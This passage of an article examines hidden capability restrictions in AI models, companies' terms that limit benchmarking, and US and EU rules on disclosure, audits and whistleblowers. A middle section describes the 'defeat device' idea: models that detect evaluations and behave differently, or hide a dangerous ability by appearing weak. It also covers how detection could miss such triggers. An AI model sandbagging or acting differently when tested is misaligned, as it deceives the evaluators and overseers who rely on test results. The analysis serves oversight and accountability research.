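Better records are technically possible. The hosting service Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that they are using the same version. But a hash of the weights alone wouldn't reveal a new classifier placed in front of the model. To track restrictions, testers would also need a dated record of changes to classifiers, system prompts and the rules for switching models.

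One person scored all the companies, although a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measured only what companies made public, so a low score doesn't show that a company secretly changed its models.

### Permission to test and publish

Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies restricted benchmarking through their terms of service. Only Cohere did so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader bans on using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. Several of the six have also worked with outside evaluators, so the figure doesn't mean that six companies forbid all independent tests.

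The broader clauses can still discourage outside testing. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its competition clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. A university researcher isn't a direct rival, but might still hesitate to publish a result that could get the department's account closed. A company can also publish a lot about its models and still make them hard for anyone to check. Cohere got the highest share of the points available to it, 62.9%, but has the clearest ban on benchmarking.

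Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect people who test models in good faith for research or public oversight. Researchers might have to explain their methods and notify the company, but the company couldn't use its terms to stop them.

### The Volkswagen comparison

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that reduced pollution only during laboratory tests. Repeating those tests wouldn't have exposed the deception, because the software would have detected them again. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they measured emissions from cars on real roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation.

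Regulators call this kind of component a defeat device. Ferrara uses the term for AI systems that recognise a test, change their behaviour without disclosing the trigger and do better by the test's own stated standard. If φ is the score on that standard, the last condition is:

average φ in tests − average φ in ordinary use ≥ Δ, where Δ > 0

Ferrara distinguishes a test's stated standard from its real purpose. Volkswagen's cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory but defeated the test's purpose, which was to find out how much they polluted. A model that hides a dangerous ability can do something similar. If the stated standard is whether the model is safe to release, such a model does well by appearing weak.

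The comparison works less well for restrictions in one field. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 depended on the subject of a request, so an evaluator and a customer who asked the same question would presumably have got equally weak answers. Testing the model in ordinary use, the equivalent of driving the car on the road, would have revealed no difference from its evaluation results. Anthropic had also disclosed the trigger in its system card.

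Ferrara's proposed detection method would probably miss such a limit too. The tester keeps the task the same and varies clues that might reveal a test, such as the wording, the user's apparent identity and signs of monitoring. A restriction on virology would affect every version of a virology question, so changing those clues would make little difference to the model's answers. Ferrara acknowledges that the method could miss triggers it doesn't vary, and has not yet tested it.

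Road testing would be much more useful against a company that lifted its restrictions only for known evaluators. Evaluators could repeat some questions through ordinary accounts and compare the answers. They would still have a harder job than the emissions researchers did, because emissions have a physical unit and a legal limit, whereas no law sets how well a chatbot must answer questions about viruses.

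### Laws already in force

US consumer law bans deceptive business practices, and it covers AI companies without any special AI law. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. This doesn't require companies to disclose every restriction. A company that quietly filtered virology papers out of its training data might not have misled anyone if it never suggested that its model was good at virology.

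The June limits on Fable 5 would test this rule more seriously. A customer working on AI development could reasonably have relied on the launch post, which didn't list that field among its restrictions. Anthropic could reply that it had disclosed the limits in the system card and expected them to affect very little traffic. But under the FTC's policy, fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading impression, and a practice aimed at a particular group can be judged by its effect on that group.

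CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't establish that either company deceived its customers. Nor do these subpoenas establish that the FTC is investigating hidden restrictions on models in particular scientific fields.

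The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure. It requires developers of general-purpose models to help companies that build products on those models understand the models' capabilities and limitations, while protecting trade secrets. A software company whose product uses a model to plan chemistry experiments could argue that a chemistry restriction is one of those limitations. A chemist using a chatbot directly would have a weaker claim, because the provision covers companies that build on the model.

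The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for new models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them, for example by demanding information or access to a model, only since 2 August 2026. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

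According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the chapter calls on its signatories to use independent evaluators and give them access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures. It makes exceptions for models already shown to be comparably safe, and for companies that can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

These evaluators look for abilities that make a model dangerous. They could find that an unrestricted model is very good at virology and recommend strong safeguards without measuring what virologists would lose. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* recognises the value of reducing biological risks without unduly weakening beneficial biomedical abilities. That passage encourages developers to make their restrictions more precise, but doesn't tell them to notify users when a restriction takes effect.

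US state laws also focus on danger. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Goyal and colleagues describe that term as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Even the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting, so a deliberately poor answer about a chemical reaction almost certainly wouldn't. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit, but the audit checks whether they follow that law's rules on catastrophic risk.

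### What new rules could add

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and by early December it had not become law. An audit could uncover a hidden restriction if the auditors had to look for one. Auditors who assessed only catastrophic risk might count the restriction as a successful safeguard and not report its effect on users.

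Abraham and Bucknall propose a rule better suited to the problem, under which companies would have to log changes to classifiers, system prompts and model-switching rules, and disclose them within a fixed period. Larger changes in a model's abilities would require new safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist because of the cost and the loss of flexibility. They also warn that a company might learn to keep its official test scores steady while the model changed in other ways.

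A disclosure rule that covers only changes would also miss a restriction present from the first day, as Anthropic's was. To cover this, companies would have to list their restrictions at release. They could name the field and date of each restriction but withhold the classifier's exact rules, to limit how much the list helps attackers. Scientists still couldn't tell from the list whether a restriction had affected a particular answer, so the service would also need to show a notice when one had.

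### What staff can reveal

If a company leaves a restriction out of its system card, as Anthropic could have done in June, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. This is especially true of restrictions made during training, because they wouldn't appear in any notice or log of blocked requests.

Employees who speak up may have little protection. When the EU published its code, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that legal protection for whistleblowers still had gaps. They recommended that the EU's AI Office set up a dedicated channel for anonymous reports. Embedded evaluators could offer another route, since employees may tell them in conversation about worries they haven't raised with management.

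An employee could provide the filtering rules or an internal message explaining why the company had removed certain chemistry papers. That would be much better evidence of intent than any benchmark score. But the employee might not know how much the filtering had weakened the model in chemistry, because the company may never have trained an unfiltered version to compare it with.
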